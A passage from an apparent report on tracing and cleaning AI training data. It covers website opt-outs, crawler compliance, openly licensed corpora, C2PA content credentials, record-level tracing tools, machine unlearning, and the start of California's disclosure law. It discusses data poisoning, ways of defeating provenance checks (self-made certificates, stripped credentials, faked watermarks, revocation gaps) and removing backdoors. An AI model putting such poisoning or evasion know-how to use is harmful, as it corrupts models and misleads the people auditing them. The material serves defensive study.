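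Do-not-train registries are central lists of objections that developers can check before training. The start-up Spawning opened one in 2022 for artists who had found their work in LAION-5B. A registry can cover work that crawlers have already collected, but only if developers choose to check it.

### How many sites opt out

Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, measured the first wave of refusals by websites. They took the 2,000 largest domains by number of tokens in each of three corpora built from Common Crawl (C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma), about 3,950 domains in all, and a random sample of 10,000 domains that appeared in all three. They used the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to recover the sites' robots.txt files and terms of service for each month from January 2016 to April 2024.

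Sites that fully blocked at least one major AI or archive crawler held about 1% of the tokens in these corpora in mid-2023 and 5–7% by April 2024. Among the largest domains, the share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year. Terms of service were stricter, restricting crawling or AI use for about 45% of C4.

These figures count a site as restricted even if it blocks only one company, and OpenAI was blocked far more than others. Among the largest C4 domains, sites holding 25.9% of tokens blocked OpenAI's crawlers, compared with 13.3% for Anthropic's and 4.1% for Meta's. Some of the difference was probably accidental. On 4.5% of sites, the owner had blocked "anthropic-ai" or "claude-web", names that Anthropic said it did not use, but had not blocked the company's real crawler.

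Later studies count websites instead of tokens, so their percentages cannot be compared directly with the earlier ones. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, found that 10.6% of the million most visited sites and 25.2% of the top thousand fully blocked GPTBot in 2025.

*Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) examined 3.4 million sites from Poland, Czechia, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany in October 2026. Between 0.70% and 3.82% of sites opted out, depending on the country, and many of their owners had not made the decision themselves. In Czechia, 78% of opt-outs came from the default settings of website platforms, nearly all of them from Shoptet, which hosts online shops. Without Shoptet's setting, the Czech rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84%. Where a platform turned the opt-out on by default, 60–95% of its sites had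 it, compared with at most 2.1% where owners had to turn it on.

Opt-out signals therefore need provenance records too. Without knowing who set a signal, a developer cannot tell whether a shopkeeper or a platform chose to opt out. A missing signal is equally hard to interpret, because most owners seem to keep the default setting.

Lawenda also found that site lists derived from Common Crawl miss about a third of Slovak opt-outs, because sites that block CCBot rarely get into the archive. Estimates of opt-outs based on a training corpus will therefore probably be too low.

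### Do crawlers comply?

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, recorded 130 self-identified bots on 36 university websites over 40 days. They posted three increasingly strict versions of robots.txt on one busy site, each for two weeks. Compliance fell as the rules became stricter. AI search crawlers rarely checked the file. AI assistants and AI data scrapers complied more than search engines' crawlers but less than the bots that marketing firms use to analyse sites.

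A smaller test, which Kim and colleagues cite, found better compliance. Seven AI crawlers visited the test site, and six obeyed robots.txt, as their operators had promised. The seventh, ByteDance's Bytespider, ignored it, and ByteDance had made no such promise. The two results are compatible if the large companies' declared training crawlers mostly comply and many other bots do not. Server logs also don't prove who runs a bot, since an impostor can use a well-known crawler's name. *terms.txt* cites an August 2025 Cloudflare report that the AI search company Perplexity had used undeclared crawlers to fetch pages from sites that had blocked its declared one.

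Datasets also retain old copies of pages that sites later block, even if the crawler complied with the sites' rules when it collected them. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled pages on popular sites from FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb that a classifier rated as educational. Over 20% of the sampled tokens collected before 2024 came from pages that their domains blocked Common Crawl from accessing by August 2025.

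### The cost of clean data

Removing sites that have opted out has a fairly small effect on the amount of training data and on average performance. For *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) deleted every FineWeb-Edu document whose site blocked AI crawlers as of January 2025, which removed 8% of the tokens. They then trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens from the filtered dataset and another on 100 billion from the original. Across ten general benchmarks, the filtered-data model averaged 42.8% and the other 42.5%, effectively a tie. The filtered-data model did worse on facts from tables and lists, and on false claims written to deceive language models. In further experiments, leaving out medical publishers that had opted out reduced medical knowledge.

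Using only openly licensed text is much more demanding, because it excludes every page without an open licence, whether or not the owner objects. To build the Common Pile, Kandpal and colleagues rejected whole sources whose licence information they did not trust, including OpenAlex, a large catalogue of research papers. They picked over 2,000 YouTube channels by hand for video transcripts. The final dataset has 30 sources. The two seven-billion-parameter models they trained on it performed about as well as Meta's 2023 models, Llama 1 and 2, of similar size and trained with similar computing power.

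Training on openly licensed text is practical, but it has produced weaker models. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) trained identical models on different corpora and found that those trained on the Common Pile's training mix or on Common Corpus, another openly licensed collection, scored lower at every scale than those trained on any curated web corpus. *MixtureVitae* (2025) describes a corpus that adds text generated by permissively licensed models, which Kandpal and colleagues had avoided for legal reasons. In the same comparison, models trained on it nearly matched those trained on FineWeb-Edu, but almost all of its gains came from two multiple-choice tests on which instruction-like training data helps. On the other nine tasks, FineWeb-Edu led 0.64 to 0.59.

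*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on only the permissively licensed articles (1,431 of 2,657) lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points. The loss may come simply from having less data.

Openly licensed text is scarcer in languages other than English. *The German Commons* (2025) gathers 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German text, about a thirtieth of the number used to pretrain one OLMo model.

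### Can the source field be trusted?

If more than half of the stated licences on a major platform were wrong, safety investigators have reason to doubt the field that names a dataset's sources too, because fewer people check it than check the licence and producers often leave it blank. Even after reading the papers, the initiative's volunteers could trace 7% of the datasets only to undisclosed web pages.

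The licence error rate does not transfer directly to source records, however. Choosing a licence takes legal judgement, and people have a motive to pick a permissive one. Naming a source is simpler, and whoever scraped a website usually knows which website it was. Repackaging makes errors more likely, because each compiler knows only the dataset they downloaded. If every compiler passed on the original source correctly nine times out of ten, independently of the others, the record would be right only 66% of the time after four repackagings (0.9⁴).

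An investigator can therefore give some weight to the source field for the last step, but should check earlier steps against the data itself and pay particular attention to blank fields. The auditors filled in more than half of the missing licences by checking the creators' own pages and papers, and the same method could recover many missing sources.

A clean licence gives almost no information about whether the content is harmful, as marlow77's comment on an openly licensed page shows. The Common Pile includes books published before 1929, and medical advice of that age can be dangerous even if its copyright status is clear. It also contains biomedical papers, and an open licence doesn't indicate whether a paper describes hazardous methods.

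Licence checks can still help safety indirectly. Kandpal and colleagues checked sites one by one, which gives an investigator a short list of known sources. But they were checking for permission, which did not require them to read the advice on those sites.

### What opt-outs leave behind

Reputable news sites block AI crawlers much more often than misinformation sites do. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared news sites that an independent rating service considers reliable with sites it considers sources of misinformation. Among those with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable sites blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The rate among reputable sites had been 23% in September 2023.

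The effect on training data is harder to establish. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that text from highly factual news outlets fell from 0.46% of FineWeb's tokens in its 2020 release to 0.26% in 2025, but other changes in the web or in the crawl could explain part of the fall. They also found that the share of FineWeb that a classifier rated as educational rose slightly, from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards.

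Fan and colleagues also removed 1,158 news publishers from their compliant corpus, and general benchmark scores barely changed. One reason may be that other sites republish the same articles. Removing the opted-out sites had lowered the share of documents that matched a long passage from the *New York Times* only from 0.354% to 0.267%. Copies keep useful facts in the corpus against the publisher's wishes, and copies of a dangerous comment would keep it there in the same way.

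General benchmarks may also miss the loss that matters most for safety. The compliant model was weak at rejecting false claims, and Fan and colleagues suggest that newspaper articles help models reject them. If a newspaper opts out its article on botulism and a recipe forum does not opt out, marlow77's advice may appear in the training data more often than the correction.

Companies with money can pay to regain access to some of this material. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde*, among others, allowed OpenAI's crawlers under licensing agreements while blocking those of its rivals. Open corpora built from Common Crawl have no such agreements, so the loss of reliable news probably most affects the models whose training data outsiders can inspect.

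## What can content credentials prove about training data?

Content credentials use cryptography to detect changes to a file, so they can prove more than a dataset card or a licence label. But as with any signed record, a file with a valid credential can still be dangerous to train on.

The content credentials format comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a non-profit standards body whose participants include Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. C2PA designed it mainly to help people judge images, video and audio online, but has also published guidance on using it for datasets and models.

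### How a credential works

Suppose the cook photographs the jar of garlic with a camera that supports content credentials. In its technical specification, C2PA (2026) describes how the camera would record the photo's origin in a signed data structure called a manifest:

1. The camera writes a set of assertions, which are statements about the photo, such as the camera model and the location.
2. It computes a hash of the image and stores it as another assertion. This hash is the hard binding, which ties the manifest to this exact file.
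3. It lists the assertions in a claim, together with a hash of each one.
4. It signs the claim with a private key and attaches a certificate, which identifies the holder of the key.
5. It embeds the whole manifest in the JPEG file.

Software called a validator checks the photo by recomputing the hashes and verifying the signature. If someone has changed a pixel, the image no longer matches the hard binding. If they also update the hash in the hard binding, that assertion no longer matches the claim. If they then rewrite the claim, the signature check fails.

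The validator also checks whether the certificate traces back, through a chain of certificates, to an authority on a trust list, such as the one C2PA maintains. If it doesn't but the signature is sound, the credential is "valid" but not "trusted". An attacker can therefore produce a valid credential with a certificate from an authority they set up themselves.

Even a trusted signature usually identifies a product rather than a person, because C2PA's trust list covers certificates issued to hardware and software. The cook's photo would have the camera's signature. If the cook typed a caption, the manifest would list it as "gathered" information, which C2PA does not attribute to the signer.

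Editing a photo adds to its record. If the cook uses an AI tool to replace the photo's background, the editing software writes a second manifest, with a new hard binding and a list of edits, and names the original photo as an ingredient. It should also copy the original's manifest into the new file so that a validator can trace the photo's history back to the camera. Later software may remove some older assertions, such as the cook's location, but it must declare the removal and cannot remove the list of edits.

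A hard binding fails even after a harmless change, such as resizing, so C2PA also allows soft bindings, which are either fingerprints computed from the content or invisible watermarks hidden in it. If a website strips the manifest from a photo, someone can use a soft binding to look for a copy of the manifest in an online repository. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) notes that fingerprint matches are only probable. A match can suggest which manifest belongs to the photo, but it can't prove that the image is unaltered.

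### The guidance for machine learning

C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* presents credentials as a defence against data poisoning, in which an attacker adds or alters training data to change how a model behaves. It recommends signing datasets and models much like photographs.

Most dataset files have no place for an embedded manifest, so the publisher puts it in a separate "sidecar" file that includes the dataset's address. For a dataset with many files, the manifest can contain a list of their addresses and hashes, called a collection data hash. C2PA recommends separate credentials for the training, test and evaluation parts, because an attacker can also harm a model by changing how the data is divided or the order in which the model trains on it. A list of hashes can verify the contents of each part, but not the training order if the training software shuffles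 the data later.

The model has its own manifest, which can list the training dataset as an ingredient and give the dataset's address and hash. C2PA's example is a model that finds brain tumours in scans. A fine-tuned model has two ingredients, the base model and the fine-tuning dataset. If a developer saves intermediate versions of a model, called checkpoints, each checkpoint's manifest should name the previous checkpoint and the training data. An investigator could then trace a released model back through its checkpoints to its datasets.

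C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026) extends the chain to a model's outputs. The credential of an AI-generated image can refer to the model's training dataset. C2PA describes this as a verifiable association between the image and the training corpus. But the hash can only verify which dataset the signer named. A developer could train a model on one dataset and name another, and detecting that would take evidence about the training run.

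Each hash also covers a whole file, so it cannot show which web page in the file someone changed.

### An example with three files

Suppose the university group divides Kitchen Pages, its recipe dataset, into three text files and signs a manifest that lists their hashes. A developer later downloads the files and checks them. The hashes in the table are invented and shortened.

| File | What happened | Hash in manifest | Hash after download | Result |
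|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 4c1a… | 4c1a… | Pass |
| 2 | After signing, an attacker changed "refrigerate the jar" to "leave the jar on the shelf" | 9be0… | e27d… | Fail |
| 3 | Before signing, marlow77 posted the comment about keeping the jar on the shelf | 51f6… | 51f6… | Pass |

The check catches the attacker who changed file 2 but not marlow77, although both put the same bad advice into the dataset. It worked as designed on file 3. C2PA's principles rule out value judgements about whether provenance data is "good" or "bad", and validators only check that it is well formed, belongs to the file and is free from tampering. The machine-learning guidance therefore overstates the protection when it offers credentials as a defence against poisoning in general. It defines poisoning to include adding malicious data to a training set, but a hash gives no protection if the attacker adds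 the data before anyone signs it. That attack is also easier on a web corpus, since marlow77 only had to post a comment, while the other attacker had to tamper with a published file.

The signature on file 3 can still help an investigator after the harm is discovered. If the file matches its hash, the investigator can conclude that the comment was already there when the group signed, and look for the cause in the crawl instead of the download server.

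The attacker could also try to hide the change to file 2 by signing a new manifest with a different key. The hashes would then match, so the developer has to check that the signature came from the university group. C2PA's trust list may not help, because it is meant for cameras and software. But the specification lets a validator's user keep a private "address book" of trusted certificates, and the developer could add the group's certificate to it.

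A genuine camera signature has the same limitation. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reports that the camera could combine several images, including one from a camera without credentials, and sign the result. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Adam Horshack showed how to make the camera sign an AI-generated image. A developer who accepted every signed Nikon file as a real photograph would have let such images into the training corpus.

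### Flaws in the specification

Golaszewski and colleagues also tested whether credentials can do what C2PA claims. The team, which included researchers from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County and the US National Security Agency, analysed version 2.2 of the specification, several validators and C2PA's certification programme. They used formal methods, mathematical techniques for finding flaws in a protocol.

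The researchers judged C2PA against five goals. C2PA claims two of them, detecting tampering with the credential and detecting changes to the protected parts of the file. The researchers added three that they consider essential: the camera and validator should agree on the timestamp, validators should agree with each other, and validators should detect a change to any part of the file. They concluded that C2PA meets none of the five. A single flaw, the weak checking of revoked certificates, is enough to defeat all five goals, so the verdict doesn't mean that every safeguard failed separately.

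When someone steals or misuses a signing key, the issuer can revoke its certificate. C2PA makes the online check for revocation optional because the query could reveal to an observer which file someone is checking. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that downloadable lists of revoked certificates would protect privacy better, but C2PA forbids validators to use them. Nikon revoked the certificate of the camera that had signed the AI image in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's validator still reported the signature as valid and another validator, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid, but neither reported the revocation.

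C2PA notes that signing software can obtain a certificate's revocation status and store it with the manifest. This helps honest signers prove that their certificates had not been revoked when they signed, but a thief with a stolen key has no reason to include a current status. A dataset developer needs less privacy than someone checking a single news photo, so it could require an online check of every signer's certificate.

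Timestamps have a different problem. An outside authority can certify that a signature existed at a given time, but nothing in the signed data refers to that timestamp, so an attacker can replace it without detection. An honest authority certifies only the time it receives the request, so an attacker could most easily make an old file look new. An investigator might then wrongly rule out a poisoned image because it seems newer than the model.

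The specification also lets software exclude some parts of a file from the hard binding. The researchers changed the GPS location in a photo from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, and a certified validator displayed the false location without a warning. This matters little for a model trained only on the pixels. Captions are a bigger concern because datasets of captioned images often take them from the surrounding web page, which an image's credential does not cover.

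Some credentials stop passing validation over time. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. Without a trusted timestamp, a credential is valid only until the signer's certificate expires. C2PA says people can validate manifests indefinitely, but the specification requires a trusted timestamp for this. Since datasets often stay in use for years, developers should check each file's credential when they collect it and save the result.

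C2PA adopted some of the researchers' suggestions in version 2.3 of the specification (January 2026). Software can now record which version of the specification it followed, which addresses one of the causes the researchers had listed for contradictory results. But validators may ignore the new field, and the online revocation check is still optional. According to Golaszewski and colleagues, version 2.4, released in April, addressed none of their concerns.

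C2PA's deployment guidance, published in July 2026, does not discuss these flaws. It tells buyers that certification is an independent signal that a product implements the standard correctly, but Golaszewski and colleagues found that the programme certified products without technical review. They examined an early version of the programme, and C2PA may have tightened it since. Still, the two accounts differ enough that a developer should test a validator before relying on it. Deliberately altered files and a revoked certificate would make a good first test.

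Fixing all of these flaws would make the check on file 2 more reliable. It would make no difference to file 3.

### Coverage and stripping

Support for the standard is growing. C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026) reports more than 500 members and 6,000 affiliates. By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed certification. These figures don't measure what share of the web's images have credentials.

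For training data collected from the web, that share is probably low. C2PA (2025) describes adoption as opt-in, so the maker of a camera or program has to choose to support the standard. A photo from before C2PA published the first version in December 2021 could have a credential only if someone added one later. That credential would show who signed the file, but it couldn't confirm what had happened to the photo before the signing.

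Credentials are also easy to lose. Taking a screenshot removes them, as does exporting the file with software that drops metadata. Goedecke, a software blogger, reports that sending an image in a Facebook message strips its credentials, and points out that most images people see online have passed through a social media server. Preserving credentials also costs platforms money, because each one adds tens or hundreds of kilobytes to a file. Still, C2PA lists LinkedIn and YouTube among the platforms that display credentials to users.

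To address stripping, C2PA combines the embedded manifest with a watermark and a fingerprint. If the manifest is gone, a developer could use the watermark or the fingerprint to look for a copy in a repository. This works only if someone stored the manifest there. Watermarks also hold little data, and attackers can sometimes remove or fake them.

Developers can also destroy the evidence themselves by resizing images, because a resized image no longer matches its hard binding. Image datasets often contain such copies. To use credentials, developers have to check the original file during collection and save the result as metadata, just as developers collecting text have to read a page's licence before extracting its text.

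Plain text is the hardest case. Version 2.3 of the specification introduced a way to embed a manifest in a text file as invisible Unicode characters, with a hash that covers the text. If a copycat site took only the list of ingredients from the recipe page, that text would no longer match the hash. If a developer's cleaning software deleted invisible characters, the manifest would disappear. PDFs and common office documents have better support, but most text in a web corpus comes from ordinary web pages.

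A missing credential is therefore weak evidence of anything. C2PA advises people to treat files with missing or invalid credentials cautiously, while the World Privacy Forum warns that content can seem less trustworthy just because it has no credential. If a developer kept only files with credentials, the corpus would be much smaller and heavily skewed towards recent work made with particular products. It would also still contain signed but harmful files, like file 3.

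### Filtering out AI-generated media

Credentials can also help developers find AI-generated images, video and audio in a corpus. Each action in a manifest can have a source label, and C2PA recommends three for generative AI. One means that a model made the whole file, another means that someone used AI to alter or extend an existing work, and the third means that the file combines several elements, at least one of them AI-generated. A separate label covers human edits.

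A filter has to read a file's entire history, because one that reads only the latest manifest could mistake an AI-generated image for human work. If someone retouches the image by hand, the latest manifest labels the edit as human, and the AI label may appear only in the manifest of the original image, called the ingredient.

Software can also record which part of a file AI changed. For the cook's photo, the manifest could give the coordinates of the new background, so a developer could exclude that area and keep the jar. In a PDF, the manifest could identify the paragraphs a model wrote. Some editing tools don't work in clearly defined regions, though, so C2PA lets them leave this information out.

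A newer assertion covers the AI model behind the file, including its name and how closely a human supervised the work. This could be valuable for safety because, if researchers discovered a hidden fault in an image generator, developers could search their datasets for its outputs. But the assertion requires only the model's type, and the name is optional.

The main weakness of such a filter is that it depends on the cooperation of the people who make and share AI media. Someone who wants AI images to pass as photographs can remove the credentials by taking screenshots. A watermark is more likely to survive, but an attacker who can fake one could add it to real photographs so that the filter discards them. The filter would therefore remove mostly images whose makers left the labels in place, and would miss other AI-generated images.

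It is unclear whether removing AI-generated material improves a model. The usual worry is that a model trained on other models' output will copy their errors and produce less varied work. The results described in earlier sections are mixed. Machine-translated data made an earlier Agaram model worse, while MixtureVitae, which includes AI-generated text, led to gains mostly on two multiple-choice tests.

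Both results concern text, so they cannot settle whether developers should filter images, but they suggest that the effect depends on the kind of synthetic data and on the task. A developer would probably do better to save the AI label as metadata than to delete every file that has one. The developer could then train one small model with the labelled files and another without them, and measure the difference.

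## How can a single record be followed through the training pipeline?

The hash in a content credential covers a whole file, but a language model's training file may contain text from millions of documents. To remove marlow77's comment, a developer has to know which part of the file came from it.

Ordinary version control is too coarse to follow a single record. Tools such as DVC have the same problem because they hash whole files, so they can identify a web page only while it has its own file. The `git blame` command is finer and shows who last changed each line of a file, but this helps only when people edit the file themselves. If a script writes the training file, `git blame` lists whoever committed the output as the author of every line, and after tokenization and packing the file no longer has lines.

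OriginBlame, which Xue released in July 2026, keeps a separate record of authors and carries it through these steps.

### How OriginBlame works

The provenance data has three layers. The author layer has an entry for each contributor, with a name, an email address and a flag that shows whether the person has withdrawn. The section layer gives each section of source material a path, a licence, a year and a list of authors. The document index has an entry for each record in the finished dataset, with a hash of the record's content and the hashes of its source sections. An investigator who finds a suspicious record can compute its hash, look it up in the index and follow the links to its authors. They can also follow the links from an author to every record that draws on that author's sections.

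The developer registers the authors and sources, then adds one command to the pipeline where it saves each record. OriginBlame relies on the source, such as a wiki's revision history, for authorship information rather than working it out itself.

Packed files need a fourth component, the token index. It stores each document's token count and sources, in order, so adding up the counts gives each document's position. Suppose the university group had used OriginBlame for Kitchen Pages and stored each comment as a separate record. Part of the index might look like this:

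| Document | Author | Tokens | Position in packed file | Bit after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garlic recipe | The cook | 400 | 1–400 | 0 |
| Comment on the recipe | marlow77 | 30 | 401–430 | 1 |
| Lentil soup recipe | Another cook | 350 | 431–780 | 0 |

If marlow77 asks for removal, the group sets the flag in marlow77's author entry. The next query follows the links from that entry and lists the affected records. For the packed file, OriginBlame produces a string with one bit per document, set to 1 if the document should be removed. The result is a forget set, the exact list of training records whose influence the developer wants to remove from a model. Researchers who study how to remove this influence usually assume that the list already exists.

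The comment also needs its own path. OriginBlame identifies a section by its path, licence and year, so a recipe and comment that shared all three would count as one section with two authors. Removing marlow77 would then remove the cook's recipe too.

### The Wikipedia and Linux tests

Xue tested the tool on 219,555 pages of Chinese Wikipedia with 482,543 contributors. The abstract's over-deletion figures, 101 times and 1.3 times, both describe deleting an entire 10,000-page dataset to remove one contributor's work. They are for two different contributors, though the abstract describes over-deletion as falling from one figure to the other, which reads like a before-and-after comparison. A user called HuangQQ had worked on 99 of the pages, so deleting all 10,000 would remove 101 times as much as necessary. InternetArchiveBot had edited 7,953, so the figure for that account is only 1.3.

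The comparison also overstates OriginBlame's advantage. Each page was a single record, so a tool that kept one file per page would have found the same 99 pages. Other people had also edited all of those pages, so deleting the pages would remove their work too.

A test on Linux kernel source code is more informative, because Xue had line-by-line authorship for the most frequently edited files. In a sample of 1,000 files, deleting every file that Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds, had worked on would remove nine times as many lines as necessary. Across about 44,000 files, the ratio fell to 1.3, perhaps because Xue had less detailed authorship data for most of them.

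Tracking slowed the processing of Wikipedia pages by 1.3–4.0% in Hugging Face Datasets and by 2.1–19.0% in Datatrove, both common frameworks. On the Linux files, it slowed Datatrove by up to 41%. The largest Wikipedia run had 712 million tokens, roughly 1/6,500 the size of OLMo's training data. In that run, the records added about 23% to storage, and finding one author's documents took 69 milliseconds.

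Editing a record changes its hash and breaks the link to its author. OriginBlame can repair such links by finding old records with similar meaning, and Xue reports that 96–98% of records regained a source after simulated edits. This repair is a safety risk because it can give a new record the source of an old one it resembles. In the 100,000-record run, Xue altered about 10,000 records and inserted about 5,000 new ones, made by garbling copies of existing records. The similarity step found matches for 13,222, so about 3,000 of the new records must have inherited a source this way. If an attacker copied the cook's recipe and changed only the storage advice, OriginBlame could list the dangerous version under the cook's name.

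Xue acknowledges several other limitations. Developers cannot add the records to an existing dataset, and the only ready-made parser is for MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia. Developers must rebuild the index whenever the data changes. OriginBlame tracks only one step, from raw source to final output. If another group turned Kitchen Pages into question-and-answer pairs, that group's records could lead back to Kitchen Pages but not to marlow77.

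### Tracing a compromised account

Suppose marlow77 had given sound cooking advice for years, until someone stole the password in March 2026 and started posting dangerous tips. A safety team could use the same query, replacing "all records by this author" with "all records from this compromised account". The team could also use the reversible flag to exclude the account's records during the investigation and restore them if the suspicion proved wrong.

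OriginBlame stores only the year of each post, so the team could keep everything from 2025 and earlier but could not separate the thief's comments from the ones the real marlow77 posted in January and February. Storing the exact time of each post would fix this, if the site displays it.

Linking records to a person is harder. Someone who wants their own work removed will usually list all of their accounts, but an attacker has reason to hide theirs. OriginBlame accepts whatever name and email address the developer supplies, and a recipe site may show only a screen name. The team could miss the attacker's other accounts, or blame an unrelated person who uses the name marlow77 on another site.

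An author query will also miss any copies of the dangerous comments that other people posted.

### Removal from The Stack

The Stack, a series of source-code datasets, has had a removal process since its first release. *The Stack* (2022) describes how developers could verify their GitHub username and have all their public repositories (project folders) left out of the next release. *SantaCoder* (2023) reports that in the first round, nine people asked for the removal of 299 repositories. The maintainers found 138 of them in the dataset and removed them.

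Later rounds of removals were slow. BigCode, the collaboration behind the first two versions of The Stack, planned to update the dataset every three months, according to its *Datasets* page. One release applied the removal requests received by 9 February 2023. For the original dataset, the changelog in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for The Stack* lists no further batch until version 1.3, which covers requests made before 29 July 2026. A gap of more than three years would be too long for a safety team that needed to remove malicious code.

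The Stack v2 used identifiers from Software Heritage, a non-profit archive that held more than 27 billion source files by December 2025, according to *From Code Archival to Knowledge Graph* (2026). Software Heritage computes each identifier from the content itself, so the identifier stays valid even if the project moves or GitHub deletes it. Lozhkov, Li and colleagues published the identifiers of their source files in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), so anyone can check whether an exact file was in the dataset. The check misses altered copies because the identifiers are hashes, which change when the file does.

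The third version, Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* (July 2026), handles copies better. It lists each file's repository, commit (saved version), path and content hash. It also lists every repository with an identical copy and gives near-copies a shared group number, which is the information that deduplication destroyed for the garlic recipe. If investigators found one malicious file, they could quickly find its copies and near-copies.

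*Fresh Data for Coding Models* notes that the crawler saved only one snapshot of each repository, without its edit history. The dataset therefore cannot show which lines a compromised account added to someone else's project. An investigator would have to use the commit number to look up the history elsewhere.

Contributors may be unable to opt their code out of a training dataset when an organization owns the repositories. In *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"*, a forum thread from the NixOS software project, one contributor objects to the use of their code but cannot opt out for this reason. Other members disagree, and one wants models to train on their code to get better at NixOS.

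### Searching for copies

Full-corpus search needs no record of authors. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes an index that lists every position in a corpus, sorted by the text that starts there. All occurrences of "keeps for months on the kitchen shelf" are next to each other in the list, so software can find them quickly, as a person finds a word in a dictionary. The index takes seven bytes per token, or about 35 terabytes for the five trillion tokens indexed so far.

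OLMoTrace, the search tool for OLMo models, uses an extended version of this index. It finds passages that match a model's answer and keeps the most distinctive, about one for every 20 tokens in the answer. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each passage, merges overlapping results and ranks the documents by relevance. Liu and colleagues designed it for people exploring a chatbot's answers, so if more than ten documents contain a passage, it shows a random ten. A safety team looking for every copy of marlow77's comment should query the index directly.

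Exact search also misses reworded copies. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that OLMoTrace often failed to rank the true source first when variables in the code were renamed, because each new name interrupted the match. The garlic advice reworded as "fine in the cupboard until spring" would escape the search in the same way. Even an exact match does not show that the document caused the answer.

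### Removing the effect from a model

Deleting a record from the corpus does not change a model already trained on it. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that "machine unlearning" should mean making the model indistinguishable from one retrained without the data to be forgotten. Many methods called unlearning only stop a model from giving certain answers. Rewording the question, training the model a little more, or quantizing it (storing its numbers less precisely) can bring back the supposedly forgotten material. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) concludes that selective forgetting is possible, but that most methods trade off practicality, completeness and robustness.

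Xue's own unlearning test had mixed results. Xue fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter model on question-and-answer pairs that another model had written from 10,000 Wikipedia pages, then tried to remove three contributors' influence. With a method called NPO, unlearning OriginBlame's forget sets raised perplexity on the remaining data (higher means worse prediction) from 5.0 to 6.3–7.0, while unlearning random sets of the same size raised it to 7.4–7.5. With a second method, RMU, the random sets did slightly better.

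The unlearning was weak. After NPO with OriginBlame's sets, the model could still reconstruct 50–88% of the answers it was meant to forget, compared with 76% before. These were single runs on one model, so the small differences may be noise, but the results don't suggest that an accurate forget set is enough for effective unlearning.

A developer can remove a record's influence from a model exactly if they prepare for it. In *Unlearning at Scale*, X (2025) logged the order of the examples, the random seeds and the learning rates during training, and saved checkpoints. Replaying the log without the unwanted records produced a model bit-for-bit identical to one from a reference run in which those records had no effect. This worked for models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, in short runs of further training on a single GPU.

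The drawback is the cost, because the replay has to start before the first unwanted record. If *m* unwanted records are scattered at random through the run, the expected share to replay is about

*m* / (*m* + 1)

One record requires repeating half of the training run, and 20 records require repeating 95% of it. Forty comments by marlow77, spread across a corpus, would require repeating almost the whole run.

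Even full retraining can fail to remove a passage if the forget set is too narrow. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues took passages that a model could complete word for word, deleted every exact copy from its training data, and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of the passages, often because near-copies remained. When they also removed partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%.

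Missing some of the bad records matters even more when the manipulation is deliberate. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) reports experiments on image classifiers in which 1% of the training data was bad. Retraining without 80% of the bad examples did not remove their effect. One method removed a backdoor with only 10% of the bad examples identified, but it failed completely on another kind of manipulation and reduced overall accuracy. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) concludes that retraining is no longer the gold standard in such cases, because undiscovered bad records stay in the data. A team that finds only the posts under one screen name could easily have less than 80% of an attacker's records.

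### The privacy cost

To honour removal requests, a developer has to store who wrote what, but that record could also help someone target a contributor. Xue recommends restricting access, deleting names and email addresses from the author layer so that only the hashed identifiers remain there, and keeping an encrypted lookup table elsewhere.

Those identifiers protect people less than they seem to, because OriginBlame computes each one from a name and email address without a secret key. Anyone who knows or guesses both can compute the same hash and look the person up. X suggests keyed pseudonyms, which no one can reproduce without the key, and warns that keeping an identifier after deleting the content may conflict with a deletion policy. BigCode has a similar problem because it stores validated removal requests to keep the removed code out of future releases.

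Removing identities altogether makes tracing harder. Lozhkov and colleagues replaced the usernames in GitHub discussions with numbers that apply only within one conversation. This protects the participants, but nobody can use the numbers to find all of one account's comments.

A safety team mainly needs to know which posts came from the same account and when each was posted. A developer could give each account a keyed pseudonym, store the exact time of each post, and leave the key with someone outside the team. The team could then remove everything an account had posted since March without looking up its owner's real name, although the posts themselves might reveal it.

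## What must developers disclose about training data by law?

A developer with good enough records could trace marlow77's comment. Outsiders can work only with what the developer discloses, and until recently the law required very little. California and the European Union now have disclosure rules for AI training data, which lawmakers wrote mainly for consumers and copyright holders. China's rules initially focused on harmful content.

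### California's AB 2013

AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026. The text, in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111*, requires developers of generative AI to document their training data on their own websites before they offer a system, or a substantial modification of one, to Californians. It covers systems released since the start of 2022, whether or not users pay. The documentation must include a "high-level summary" of the datasets that covers at least twelve topics:

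1. their sources or owners
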